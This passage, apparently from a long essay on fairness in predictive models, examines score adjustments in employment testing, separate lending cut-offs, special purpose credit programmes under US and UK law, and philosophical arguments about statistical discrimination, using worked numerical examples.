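The committee then estimated how much the adjustment would reduce predictive accuracy. If the offices referred the top 20% of majority applicants by raw score, they would refer only 4% of minority applicants. Ranking within groups would raise the minority figure to 20% and lower the correlation between the scores used for referral and job performance from 0.22 to 0.20. If the test also over-predicted minority performance, the correlation would fall more, from 0.23 to 0.18. These correlations are below 0.30 because they come from the 72 studies with separate results by race, which the committee left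 uncorrected. The committee considered such losses trivial for an employer that hires one applicant in three, but more serious for one with ten or twenty good candidates for each job.

The National Academies recommended that the offices continue to adjust scores, but more openly. They called the failure to tell applicants about the adjustments "deceptive", and proposed reporting each person's ranking within a named group and their chance of being an above-average worker. They also suggested referring everyone who qualified on either the raw or the adjusted score. In their example, an employer that would have seen four applicants would see six. No white applicant would lose a referral, although each would face more competition for the job.

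### The objections and the 1991 ban

Gottfredson objected that a weak test wrongly rejects low scorers of every ethnicity, but the adjustment raised the scores of all Black and Hispanic applicants and nobody else. A white applicant with a low score got no help, despite being just as likely to be a good worker as a Black applicant with the same score. And because the offices referred the highest scorers first, the adjustment mainly benefited minority applicants who already had relatively high scores.

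She also recalculated the carpenters' results after an adjustment large enough to give good workers nearly equal chances. Fourteen of the 16 good Black carpenters now passed, but so did 17 of the 29 poor ones. Of the Black carpenters who passed, 45% were good at the job, down from 62%.

That is a real drawback, but the carpenters are an extreme case. The two groups' job ratings differed by about one standard deviation, whereas the committee's assumptions for typical jobs imply a difference of about 0.2 to 0.35. The ratings might also have been biased. Gottfredson is more convincing when she argues that the committee presented a political choice as a scientific one. The data can show how many good workers a test rejects and how many poor ones an adjustment lets in, but not how to weigh one error against the other. The committee partly conceded this when it wrote that psychometrics alone could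 not settle how to use the test fairly.

In 1990 Labor Secretary Elizabeth Dole announced a two-year moratorium on the test. Congress was then debating a civil rights bill that opponents called a quota bill, and its sponsors accepted a ban on score adjustments to help answer that charge. Section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers and employment agencies to "adjust the scores of, use different cutoff scores for, or otherwise alter the results" of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

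The ban covers adjustments of any size and for any purpose, including correcting an error in the test. It probably also applies to scores from a hiring model, since they serve the same purpose as test results. It does not stop employers from treating small score differences as meaningless. In *Chicago Firefighters Local 2 v. City of Chicago* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted score bands, which treat everyone within a range as equal, but said that bands adopted to make Black candidates' scores look higher would be unlawful.

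### Separate cut-offs for lower-income areas

Section 106 applies only to employment. A lender that set a lower cut-off for one ethnic group would break Regulation B, which forbids lenders to consider race in credit decisions. But a lender could set a separate cut-off for applicants from poorer areas, who are more likely to belong to ethnic minorities.

The Philadelphia Fed's *Advancing Fairness in Lending Through Machine Learning* proposes leaving neighbourhood out of the model that predicts default and using it afterwards, to set a fairness goal and make the lending decision. The proposal follows from a comparison of standard and more advanced models for applicants inside and outside low- and moderate-income areas. The advanced models predicted default better for both groups, but the gap in accuracy between them did not shrink, and a smaller share of applicants from the poorer areas still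 got credit.

The cost of a separate cut-off depends on how many extra borrowers default. Suppose a lender earns $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $9,000 on each default, and 1,000 people apply from each type of area:

| Risk of default | Average profit per loan | Lower-income areas | Other areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $600 | 300 | 500 |
| 8% | $200 | 300 | 300 |
| 12% | −$200 | 200 | 200 |
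| 20% | −$1,000 | 200 | 0 |

The lender expects to earn $600,000 with a cut-off of 10% for everyone. It approves 81% of the applicants in other areas who would repay, but only 63% of those in lower-income areas. If it raises the cut-off to 15% in lower-income areas, it approves 82% of the applicants there who would repay. The 200 additional loans lose an average of $200 each, which reduces the lender's expected profit by $40,000, or about 7%.

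Of the 200 extra borrowers, 176 repay. The other 24 default, which harms them as well as the lender, because a default stays on their credit records. A lender might cover the cost by adopting a more accurate model at the same time, but that model would be more profitable without the separate cut-off. Neighbourhood is also an imprecise measure of disadvantage. The lower cut-off helps a well-paid newcomer to a poor area but not a poor applicant who lives just outside it.

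The Philadelphia Fed says that current US rules also keep lenders from using information, such as neighbourhood, that is highly correlated with a protected attribute. The CFPB has since taken a more permissive position, confirming in its 2026 rule that lenders may direct programmes at particular areas or income levels if people of every ethnicity can apply and the criteria are not proxies or pretexts. A lender that chose poorer areas because of their residents' incomes should therefore be safer than one that chose them for their ethnic make-up.

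### What an aware model adds when diversity is a goal

Separate cut-offs work best with a model that ranks people accurately within each group, and such a model may need ethnicity as a feature. Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and colleagues (2018) made this argument in *Algorithmic Fairness*, using data from a national study that followed American students from about age 14 into their twenties. They predicted which students would get good grades at college, once with race as a feature and once without. Whatever share of Black students a college wanted to admit, the model that included race selected students who went on to do better than those selected by the model without it.

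To see why, suppose a college predicts success by adding up test scores and school grades, and nearly all its past students come from group A. In that group, both numbers are equally informative. In group B, a point on the test is worth only half as much as a point in school grades, perhaps because few of its members could afford coaching and their scores depend more on luck. Two applicants from group B have these results:

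| | Test score | School grades | Blind model | Aware model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant | 80 | 60 | 140 | 100 |
| Second applicant | 60 | 75 | 135 | 105 |

The blind model ranks the first applicant above the second, although the second is more likely to succeed. If the college has already decided how many people to admit from group B, it only needs to rank applicants correctly within that group. The aware model does this, and the group's lower total scores don't hurt its members because they compete only with one another.

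A lender that cares only about profit applies one cut-off to everyone rather than deciding in advance how many loans each group will get, so lower predictions for a group mean fewer approvals. In Coots and colleagues' audit of the online lending platform, adding ethnicity would have cut Black applicants' approval rate by about three percentage points. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues show that a model that uses ethnicity can help a disadvantaged group when the decision-maker also wants to help that group, but they do not show that a lender would use the extra information that way.

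American lenders could not lawfully follow this advice. It would also be unlawful for nearly all American colleges, because the Supreme Court ended their race-conscious admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023).

### Special purpose credit programmes

American law has been more permissive towards loan programmes reserved for a group. ECOA bans credit discrimination but allows lenders to refuse people outside the group under three kinds of programme. A federal, state or local law may authorise credit for an economically disadvantaged class of people. A non-profit organisation may lend only to its own members or to such a class. A for-profit lender may offer a programme "to meet special social needs" if it follows the standards in the CFPB's Regulation B.

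Until July 2026, a bank could use ethnicity to define the disadvantaged group that a loan programme would favour. The bank had to set out in a written plan which group the programme would serve, how it would lend, and either when the programme would end or when the bank would review the need for it. It also had to find that, under its usual standards, members of the group probably would not get the credit or would get it on worse terms. It could base this finding on its own research or on outside sources, such as public mortgage data. For example, a bank that refused many Black applicants because they had too little saved for a deposit could offer Black buyers $5,000 towards one.

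Supporters told the CFPB that these programmes directly address the effects of past exclusion. One commenter wrote that typical white families hold about $300,000 in wealth and typical Black families about $45,000, and blamed the gap on federal housing policies that had shut Black families out of subsidised mortgages. A model trained to predict default is not designed to correct for that history and may penalise applicants for its effects.

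The main objection is that ethnicity is a crude measure of need. A Black buyer with wealthy parents would qualify for the $5,000, while a white buyer with no savings would not. A lender could reach many of the same people by using savings or income instead. But it would miss some of the people it wanted to help if Black and white applicants with the same income differ in how much their families can lend them.

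Few lenders used the exemption before 2021, when regulators began to encourage it. In 2022 Wells Fargo set aside $150 million to lower mortgage rates for Black customers. In 2023 the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders acquired about 15,000 loans from special purpose programmes, or 0.8% of their purchases. One commenter put the total for 2022 to 2024 at 57,282 loans, with $81.9 million in subsidies, or about $1,430 per loan. Both loan counts cover programmes of every kind, so those based on ethnicity were an even smaller part of the market.

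### The 2026 bar on for-profit lenders

Since 21 July 2026, for-profit lenders have not been allowed to use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for these loan programmes. The ban also covers programmes they only participate in, so a bank can't avoid it by working through a charity. Lenders may still use religion, marital status, age or income from public assistance, but they need evidence that each borrower would otherwise be refused credit because of that characteristic. They must also explain why a neutral programme would not work.

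NCLC, a borrowers' advocacy group, says that these conditions make for-profit programmes "functionally unavailable". Other critics point out that a lender would have to state that, without the programme, it would have refused each borrower for a reason that ECOA usually forbids. If a court struck down only the bar on ethnicity, the evidence requirement would apply to ethnicity too, and a bank would have to show that it would otherwise have refused each Black borrower for being Black, which no lender is likely to admit.

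The CFPB reasons that a programme reserved for one group discriminates against everyone else, so it is justified only if the group could not otherwise get credit. It relies on a 1976 congressional report that describes the exemption for such programmes as meant for people who "would effectively be denied credit". The law now forbids lenders to refuse anyone because of race, and the CFPB found no evidence that people in any credit market would be denied credit for that reason without these programmes.

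The CFPB has a good textual argument for its power to set conditions, because ECOA protects for-profit programmes only if they meet the agency's standards, and the exemption does not mention race. Its argument about need is weaker, because Congress created the exemption in the same 1976 Act that added race to ECOA, so it evidently did not think that banning discrimination made such programmes unnecessary. The CFPB replies that 50 years of enforcement have changed credit markets, which may be true but does not show that no group still has special needs. Commenters also noted that the CFPB relied on a congressional report here after giving little weight to a similar one on disparate impact.

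The CFPB expects the new rule to have little effect on lending because the programmes are rare. Their rarity also limits the benefit it can claim for borrowers who were ineligible for them. Community banks wanted to keep the old rule, and ICBA's *Agencies rescind SPCP statement* (2026) repeats the trade group's view that the programmes will be less effective at widening access to credit in underserved areas if they can't use race or sex. The law firm Steptoe advises lenders to redesign their programmes around income, geography or other economic criteria.

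Federal agencies have also withdrawn guidance that encouraged these programmes. On 17 June 2026 the CFPB withdrew a December 2020 advisory on how to write a programme plan. It called the advisory "now outdated", according to Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*. On 25 August, the CFPB, the Justice Department, the housing department and four financial regulators cancelled a 2022 statement in favour of the programmes in the *Interagency Rescission of the Interagency Statement on Special Purpose Credit Programs* (2026). The Federal Reserve, the eighth agency behind the 2022 statement, withdrew it separately, according to the Consumer Finance Monitor.

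The seven agencies now say that federal law does not authorise general "equity" initiatives without specific cases of unlawful discrimination. That goes further than the CFPB's own rule, which leaves the conditions for non-profit and government programmes unchanged. A non-profit lender still has to consider the Fair Housing Act, which contains no similar exemption. The housing department has withdrawn its 2021 guidance that such programmes could comply with that act. A lender could also face a claim under Section 1981, the 1866 law on equal rights to make contracts. In 2024 a federal appeals court relied on it to halt a contest run by the Fearless Fund, a venture capital firm, that offered $20,000 grants only to businesses owned by Black women. It is unclear whether complying with ECOA would protect a lender from the same claim.

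### Government loan relief by race

The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection binds governments but not private lenders. Courts apply "strict scrutiny" when a government uses race, which means the government must have a compelling reason, such as remedying specific discrimination it took part in, and must use race no more than necessary. A government programme can therefore be unconstitutional even if ECOA exempts it.

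In March 2021 Congress told the Agriculture Department to pay off certain farm loans held by "socially disadvantaged" farmers, at a cost of about $4 billion. The department defined this group as Black, American Indian, Hispanic, Asian and Pacific Islander farmers. Each would receive 120% of what they owed, with the extra 20% meant to cover taxes. Payments did not depend on how well the farm was doing, and a white farmer with the same debt would get nothing even if close to bankruptcy.

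White farmers sued in several states, and federal judges in Wisconsin, Florida and Texas blocked the debt relief payments within four months. The government had substantial evidence of past discrimination, including a 1999 settlement with Black farmers whom the Department of Agriculture had treated unfairly. But in *Wynn v. Vilsack* (2021), the Florida judge found that the relief was poorly matched to that history. The relief went to every eligible borrower, whether or not the department had discriminated against them, and gave the most to those with the largest loans. Farmers whom the department had refused to lend to at all, perhaps the worst affected, had no debt to cancel.

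Congress repealed the programme in August 2022, before the courts had made a final ruling. It created two replacements: help for financially distressed borrowers of any ethnicity, and a $2.2 billion fund for farmers who had suffered discrimination in the department's lending. In 2024 the department paid about $2 billion from that fund to more than 43,000 people. Applicants had to describe the discrimination they had experienced, which took longer than cancelling debts by race but directed the money to people with a specific complaint.

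Later rulings have been similar, including two from Texas in 2024 that the CFPB cites. In *Nuziard v. Minority Business Development Agency*, a judge held that a federal agency could not presume from business owners' race that they were disadvantaged. In *Strickland v. Department of Agriculture*, another judge stopped the department from using race or sex to allocate certain disaster payments. The CFPB did not decide whether ECOA's exemption is unconstitutional, but it cited such rulings as a reason to narrow the exemption. Supporters of the programmes reply that these cases concern government spending, whereas a bank that chooses to lend its own money is a private actor.

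### Positive action in the EU and the UK

European law calls measures that favour a disadvantaged group "positive action". The Race Equality Directive allows but does not require member states to adopt them. The EU's Court of Justice has set most of the limits in cases about sex. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a German rule that preferred women to equally qualified men, as long as an employer could still choose a man for reasons specific to him. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule under which universities had to appoint a sufficiently qualified woman ahead of a better-qualified man. If the Court takes the same approach to ethnicity, an employer could use ethnicity to choose between equally qualified candidates but could not set a pass mark of 65 for one group and 70 for everyone else.

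Section 159 of the UK's Equality Act has a similar rule for recruitment and promotion. An employer may prefer a candidate from a disadvantaged or under-represented group if she is "as qualified as" the other candidate and the preference is proportionate. The employer may not have a general policy of favouring the group. In *Furlong v Chief Constable of Cheshire Police* (2019), a police force treated all 127 candidates who passed its interview as equally qualified, then gave priority to those from under-represented groups. An employment tribunal ruled that this discriminated against a white heterosexual man who had done very well at the interview.

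The case matters to employers that use predictive models. If a model gives two applicants a 0.62 and a 0.61 probability of a good job rating, the employer can reasonably call them tied. It would struggle to justify calling 0.62 and 0.51 a tie merely because both are above its cut-off of 0.5. A less accurate model produces more plausible ties, so this rule, like the American adjustment for the aptitude test, leaves more room to favour a group when predictions are poor.

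Loan programmes fall under section 158, which allows proportionate measures to overcome a group's disadvantages, meet its particular needs or increase its participation in an activity. It doesn't require equal qualifications. In *R (Z) v Hackney* (2020), the Supreme Court used the section to uphold a small housing association's policy of letting its homes almost entirely to Orthodox Jewish families. The court accepted that these families faced discrimination in the private market and needed large homes close to their community. The association owned only about 1% of the social housing in the borough, so other families lost little.

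That case concerned religion, but section 158 also covers ethnicity. A British lender could therefore argue for a small loan fund for Black business owners if it had evidence of the disadvantage and could show that a fund open to everyone would not work as well. Charities have a separate exception that lets them limit their help to an ethnic group, though not to a group defined by colour. A mainstream bank that gave one group lower interest rates on all its loans would find it much harder to prove that this was proportionate.

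## Arguments for and against judging people by group statistics

Sargeant and Magnusson point out that UK law forbids a lender to treat someone worse because of ethnicity, even if the difference in risk between groups is real. Economists use the term "statistical discrimination" for treating people differently because of an accurate generalisation about their group rather than dislike of it. The law doesn't settle whether this is morally wrong, which may depend on whom it helps.

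Suppose Anna and Beth each apply for a one-year loan of $10,000. Their files show the same income, debts and payment history. Anna belongs to group A and Beth to group B, which past discrimination has left poorer. Earlier borrowers with the same file were split evenly between the two groups, and 8% of those in group A and 12% of those in group B defaulted. A model that ignores group membership therefore predicts a 10% risk of default for both women. If the lender wants to earn 5% on average and recovers nothing from defaults, it will charge them both about 16.7% interest. With a model that uses group membership, it would charge Anna about 14.1% and Beth about 19.3%.

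### Equal prices for equal risks

The main argument for the aware model has three premises. Fairness means treating like cases alike. For a lender, two applicants are alike if they are equally likely to repay. The best estimate of that likelihood uses all the relevant information, including ethnicity. If all three are true, Anna and Beth are not alike, and a fair lender will charge them different prices.

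The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes two philosophers with views of this kind. Brian Hedden thinks a risk score must be equally good evidence about members of every group. By that standard the blind model is unfair, because it gives a score of 10% both to people like Anna, whose risk is 8%, and to people like Beth, whose risk is 12%. Benjamin Eva thinks it is unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when one is riskier.

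Lily Hu objects that no imperfect score can mean the same thing for every group, because each person belongs to many groups. Suppose a quarter of the group B borrowers with Beth's file have wealthy relatives and default 6% of the time, while the rest default 14% of the time. The aware model's 12% is the correct average for these borrowers but is wrong for both subgroups. Correcting one error is better than correcting none, as Hedden's supporters could reply, but that doesn't explain why the lender should correct for ethnicity rather than look for information about family wealth.

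The first premise also has exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that airports scan everyone's bags, although some travellers are much less likely than others to carry anything forbidden, and many people would think it less fair to single out the risky ones. But a scan takes a safe traveller only a minute or two, while the blind model costs Anna about $250.

That $250 leads to another argument for using ethnicity, that a blind model makes some people pay for other people's risk. The usual answer, which the Supreme Court gave in *Manhart*, is that insurance always does this. Lenders also pool people whose risks differ in ways they can't see. Anna's better complaint is that the blind model puts the cost on people who resemble group B on paper instead of sharing it among all borrowers. Those people, like the members of group A in the earlier example who had recently moved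 house, may be no richer than Beth.

### Whether any prediction judges an individual

Beth can object that she has never defaulted and that the lender is charging her for what other people did. *Differences That Make a Difference* (Hinsch, 2022) describes a similar case in hiring, in which an employer hesitates to promote women because more women than men leave promising careers for family reasons. This seems unfair to an ambitious woman who has never considered leaving.

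The standard reply is that every prediction about a person relies on information about groups. *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* (Beeghly, 2018) quotes the philosopher Michael Levin, who wrote that people "must always be judged by the classes to which they belong". A lender can't observe whether an applicant will repay, so it can only look at whether other people who had something in common with the applicant did.

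Even credit history is partly group evidence. It records an applicant's own conduct, but what it predicts depends on how other people with the same record behaved later. The model treats someone who missed a payment while in hospital like someone who overspent. Age involves no conduct, and postcode involves less than credit history does, because applicants can choose only among places they can afford. A postcode counts against an applicant because their neighbours defaulted.

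A rule that lenders may consider only conduct would exclude age and probably postcode, as well as ethnicity. Anyone who accepts the use of age but not ethnicity therefore needs another reason. One possible reason is that everyone who lives long enough passes through every age, so higher prices for the young partly even out over a lifetime, while someone charged more because of their ethnicity could be charged more for life.

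Philosophers have tried to define "treating people as individuals" without forbidding all generalisation. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's definition requires a decision to take account of all the relevant information that is reasonably available. Surprisingly, this means it is the blind lender that fails to treat Beth as an individual. Beeghly objects that the definition is too permissive. A bigot who grew up in a closed sect, without access to evidence against his stereotypes, would meet it. A lender could also meet it using ethnicity and a very thin file, as long as better information was too expensive to obtain.

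Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, bases the requirement on respect for a person's autonomy. In the version Beeghly quotes, a decision-maker must give reasonable weight to evidence of how someone has shaped her own life, and must not disparage her ability to make choices. Svea, the lender in the Finnish case, never asked about the applicant's income and would probably fail this test. A lender that gave Beth's payment record full weight and then also considered her ethnicity might pass. So Eidelson's requirement is a stronger objection to crude uses of ethnicity than to careful ones.

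Some decisions call for judging people on their conduct alone. In *The Ethics and Etiquette of Statistical Discrimination*, the economist Bryan Caplan points out that a professor could assess students more accurately by combining their classroom work with outside information. It would still be wrong, because universities promise to grade students on their work. The Prindle Institute's *Stereotyping and Statistical Generalization* argues that punishing someone requires knowing that she did wrong, which statistics alone can't establish. Lending differs from both cases because lenders can't know in advance whether an applicant will repay, and they don't usually promise to ignore evidence about it.

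### Hellman on compounding injustice

In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, the law professor Deborah Hellman (2020) objects to some predictions even when they are accurate, because using them adds to a harm the person has already suffered. She imagines a woman called Amy whose partner has abused her. Victims of abuse are more likely to die in the coming year, so a life insurer that prices accurately will charge Amy more. The insurer did not cause the abuse, but it uses the abuse as its reason for charging her more, and so adds a financial harm to it.

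Hellman calls this compounding injustice. She argues that anyone who takes an injustice, or its immediate effects, as a reason for making the victim worse off becomes partly responsible for the extra harm. This always counts against the action, although other reasons may outweigh it. If discrimination by employers left group B with lower savings and therefore more defaults, the lender has this reason not to charge Beth more. The lender may not know what caused the defaults, but Hellman replies that it should act on the best evidence it has, and that the reason is weaker when injustice is less likely to be the cause.

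Following the principle could be expensive. Hellman suggests that insurers spread the cost by charging everyone slightly more, but an insurer that did this alone would lose customers to its competitors. A law that applied to all insurers would prevent this. She cites a count of 42 US states that ban at least some insurance discrimination against victims of domestic violence.

Hellman's principle also applies to features other than ethnicity. In another of her examples, a man earns less because employers discriminated against him. A lender that marks him down for his low income compounds that injustice, and it may do so too if it uses his credit history or health instead. Leaving ethnicity out of a model is therefore not enough to satisfy her principle. She developed the idea in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2017) from a 1969 case about a seemingly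 neutral seniority system that kept Black workers out of a company's better-paid jobs.

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, thinks Hellman's view goes too far. He compares the lender to a company that opens shops wherever it finds unmet demand. If one site is near a shop that is struggling after a robbery, the company has no special duty to stay away, because the robbery was not its reason for coming. Similarly, a lender that considers income would do so even in a world without discrimination. Hellman replies that employers and lenders are not bystanders, because they choose their criteria knowing how people came to differ.

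Eidelson's objection is stronger for Darnell's income than for Beth's ethnicity. Income affects anyone's ability to repay, whereas ethnicity predicts default only because something made the groups different. If that was discrimination, the lender is making use of it. Eidelson's second example is harder for Hellman to answer. Suppose Beth is a wealthy recent immigrant who has suffered little discrimination. Charging her more because of her ethnicity compounds no injustice against her, yet it seems just as objectionable.

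### The social meaning of ethnicity

Eidelson argues that a lender that profits from a racial gap appears to accept it, whether or not the applicant has suffered from it. Hellman also believes that openly classifying people by race is more likely to demean them than a neutral rule with unequal effects. A surcharge for a short job history isn't demeaning in the same way.

Borrowers see only a price, so if nobody learns that the model uses ethnicity, it is unclear what message Beth receives. But Eidelson relies mainly on effects, and the surcharge would have the same economic effects even if it stayed secret. He argues that inequality does more damage when it follows race. Where neighbourhoods and friendships are segregated, many of Beth's relatives and friends will pay the surcharge too, and will have less money to lend her in an emergency. Other people come to associate her group with failure,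 and feel less sympathy for those who are poor.

This argument would apply even if no wrongdoing had caused the gap between the groups. It also depends on the facts. Eidelson accepts that if a bank relaxed its standards and many of the new borrowers lost their homes, the stricter standards might be better for the group.

Lippert-Rasmussen's more basic objection, in *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust*, is that distributive justice concerns individuals, not group averages. A transfer from poor members of group A to rich members of group B would narrow the gap between the groups, but few people would call it just. Eidelson holds that the aim is to reduce a social harm, and that members of group B benefit because helping them changes the pattern, not because each is more deserving. This position is coherent, but a poor applicant from group A may not find it satisfying.

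According to a summary of his chapter, Hinsch denies that the use of ethnicity is what makes discrimination wrong. Eidelson could largely agree. On Eidelson's account, ethnicity matters because of how a society treats it, so other features can become equally harmful, as postcodes did when US appraisal maps gave the lowest rating to areas with Black residents.

### A belief that creates its own evidence

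The arguments so far take the difference between the groups as given. In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993), the economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury showed that employers' use of a statistic can make it true. They imagine two groups of workers with the same abilities and the same range of training costs. Employers want only trained workers for their better jobs. They can't see who has trained, but they know each worker's group and the result of an imperfect test.

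In one of their examples, converted into dollars, workers' training costs are spread evenly between $0 and $10,000, and the better job is worth $7,000 to anyone who gets it. Trained workers pass the test 70% of the time, untrained workers fail it 80% of the time, and all other results are unclear. An employer gains $2 from promoting a trained worker for every $3 it loses by promoting an untrained one. With these numbers, promoting people with unclear results pays only if at least half the group has trained.

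| | Employers trust the group | Employers doubt the group |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear test result | Promoted | Not promoted |
| Chance of the better job with training | 100% | 70% |
| Chance without training | 20% | 0% |
| Value of training to a worker | $5,600 | $4,900 |
| Share who train | 56% | 49% |

Workers train if training is worth more to them than what they give up for it. In the group that employers trust, 56% train, and in the group they doubt, 49% do. The first rate is above half and the second is below, so employers are right about both groups. Ethnicity now predicts who has trained, although the two groups started out identical. An employer that understood this still couldn't fix it alone, because workers decide whether to train before they know which employer they will meet.

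This is a serious problem for the argument from accuracy, because a perfectly calibrated model would help keep the gap in place. Extra interviews, like those the exploring algorithm chose in the hiring study, can correct a false belief about a group, but here the belief is true. Something similar could happen with loans. At 19.3% interest Beth owes about $11,930, compared with $11,410 at 14.1%, and the larger debt could itself cause some of the defaults that justify the higher rate. However, Coate and Loury prove only that a gap can arise this way. They don't show how much of any real gap has this cause.

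In Coate and Loury's model, forcing every employer to ignore ethnicity would solve the problem, because both groups would gain equally from training. They doubted that regulators could enforce such a rule without seeing everything an employer considers. The rule is easier to enforce when employers use a predictive model, because a regulator can inspect the model's inputs and rerun it.

Krishnamurthy and Edlin, in *Affirmative Action and Stereotypes in Higher Education Admissions*, find that stereotypes caused by existing social inequality can survive group-blind admissions. If one group's scores are lower overall and a college sets the same pass mark for everyone, the students it admits from that group may still have lower scores on average. To remove that difference, the college would have to set a higher pass mark for the disadvantaged group, which hardly anyone would think fair.

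Requiring equal promotion rates can also backfire. If the doubted group makes up 5% of workers in the example, employers can comply most cheaply by promoting about a fifth of the group's members who fail the test. Members then have less reason to train, and the share who train falls from 49% to 44%. With other numbers, the same policy eliminates the stereotype. Coate and Loury conclude that rewarding workers directly for advancing would be more reliable than requiring employers to promote them.

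### When ethnicity raises the disadvantaged applicant's score

Now suppose that among people with the same file as Anna and Beth, 12% of group A default but only 8% of group B. This could happen if lenders had often refused group B credit in the past, so its members' records understate their ability to repay. Under the blind model, both women still pay 16.7%, but under the aware model, Beth pays 14.1% and Anna pays 19.3%.

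| Principle | Ethnicity lowers Beth's score | Ethnicity raises Beth's score |
|---|---|---|
| Charge equal prices for equal risks | Use it | Use it |
| Judge people only on their conduct | Don't use it | Don't use it |
| Avoid compounding injustice | A reason against using it | Often a reason for using it |
| Reduce inequality between ethnic groups | Usually don't use it | Usually use it |
| Avoid self-fulfilling beliefs | Don't use it if it discourages effort | Depends on how it affects effort |

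The principle of equal prices for equal risks and the principle of judging only conduct each give the same answer in both cases. Anyone who holds the first has to accept Beth's 19.3% in the original case, and anyone who holds the second has to accept that Beth now pays about $250 too much under a rule intended to protect her. Women on the online platform that Coots and colleagues audited were in a similar position, because the blind model overestimated their risk. A person who appeals to accuracy when the statistics count against group B, and to individual judgement when they count in its favour, isn't applying either principle.

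Hellman and Eidelson can give different answers in the two cases without contradicting themselves, because they object to making a disadvantage worse, not to using ethnicity as such. If Beth's record looks bad because of past refusals, a lender that takes it at face value compounds that injustice, and adding her ethnicity would help to correct it.

They would still have to justify the result to Anna. If the state unjustly underfunded her school and she earns little as a result, charging her 19.3% might also compound an injustice. Hellman's principle applies to victims of injustice whatever their ethnicity, so it would give the lender a reason to favour Anna as well as Beth. Eidelson's concern about inequality between groups would still favour Beth, but he also thinks it matters morally how badly off each person already is, which could favour Anna if she is poorer than Beth.

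Coate and Loury's model gives no general answer in the second case. A lower interest rate might encourage members of group B to build good payment records, because those records would now get them cheaper loans. But if lenders approved them almost regardless of their records, they would gain less from having a good one.
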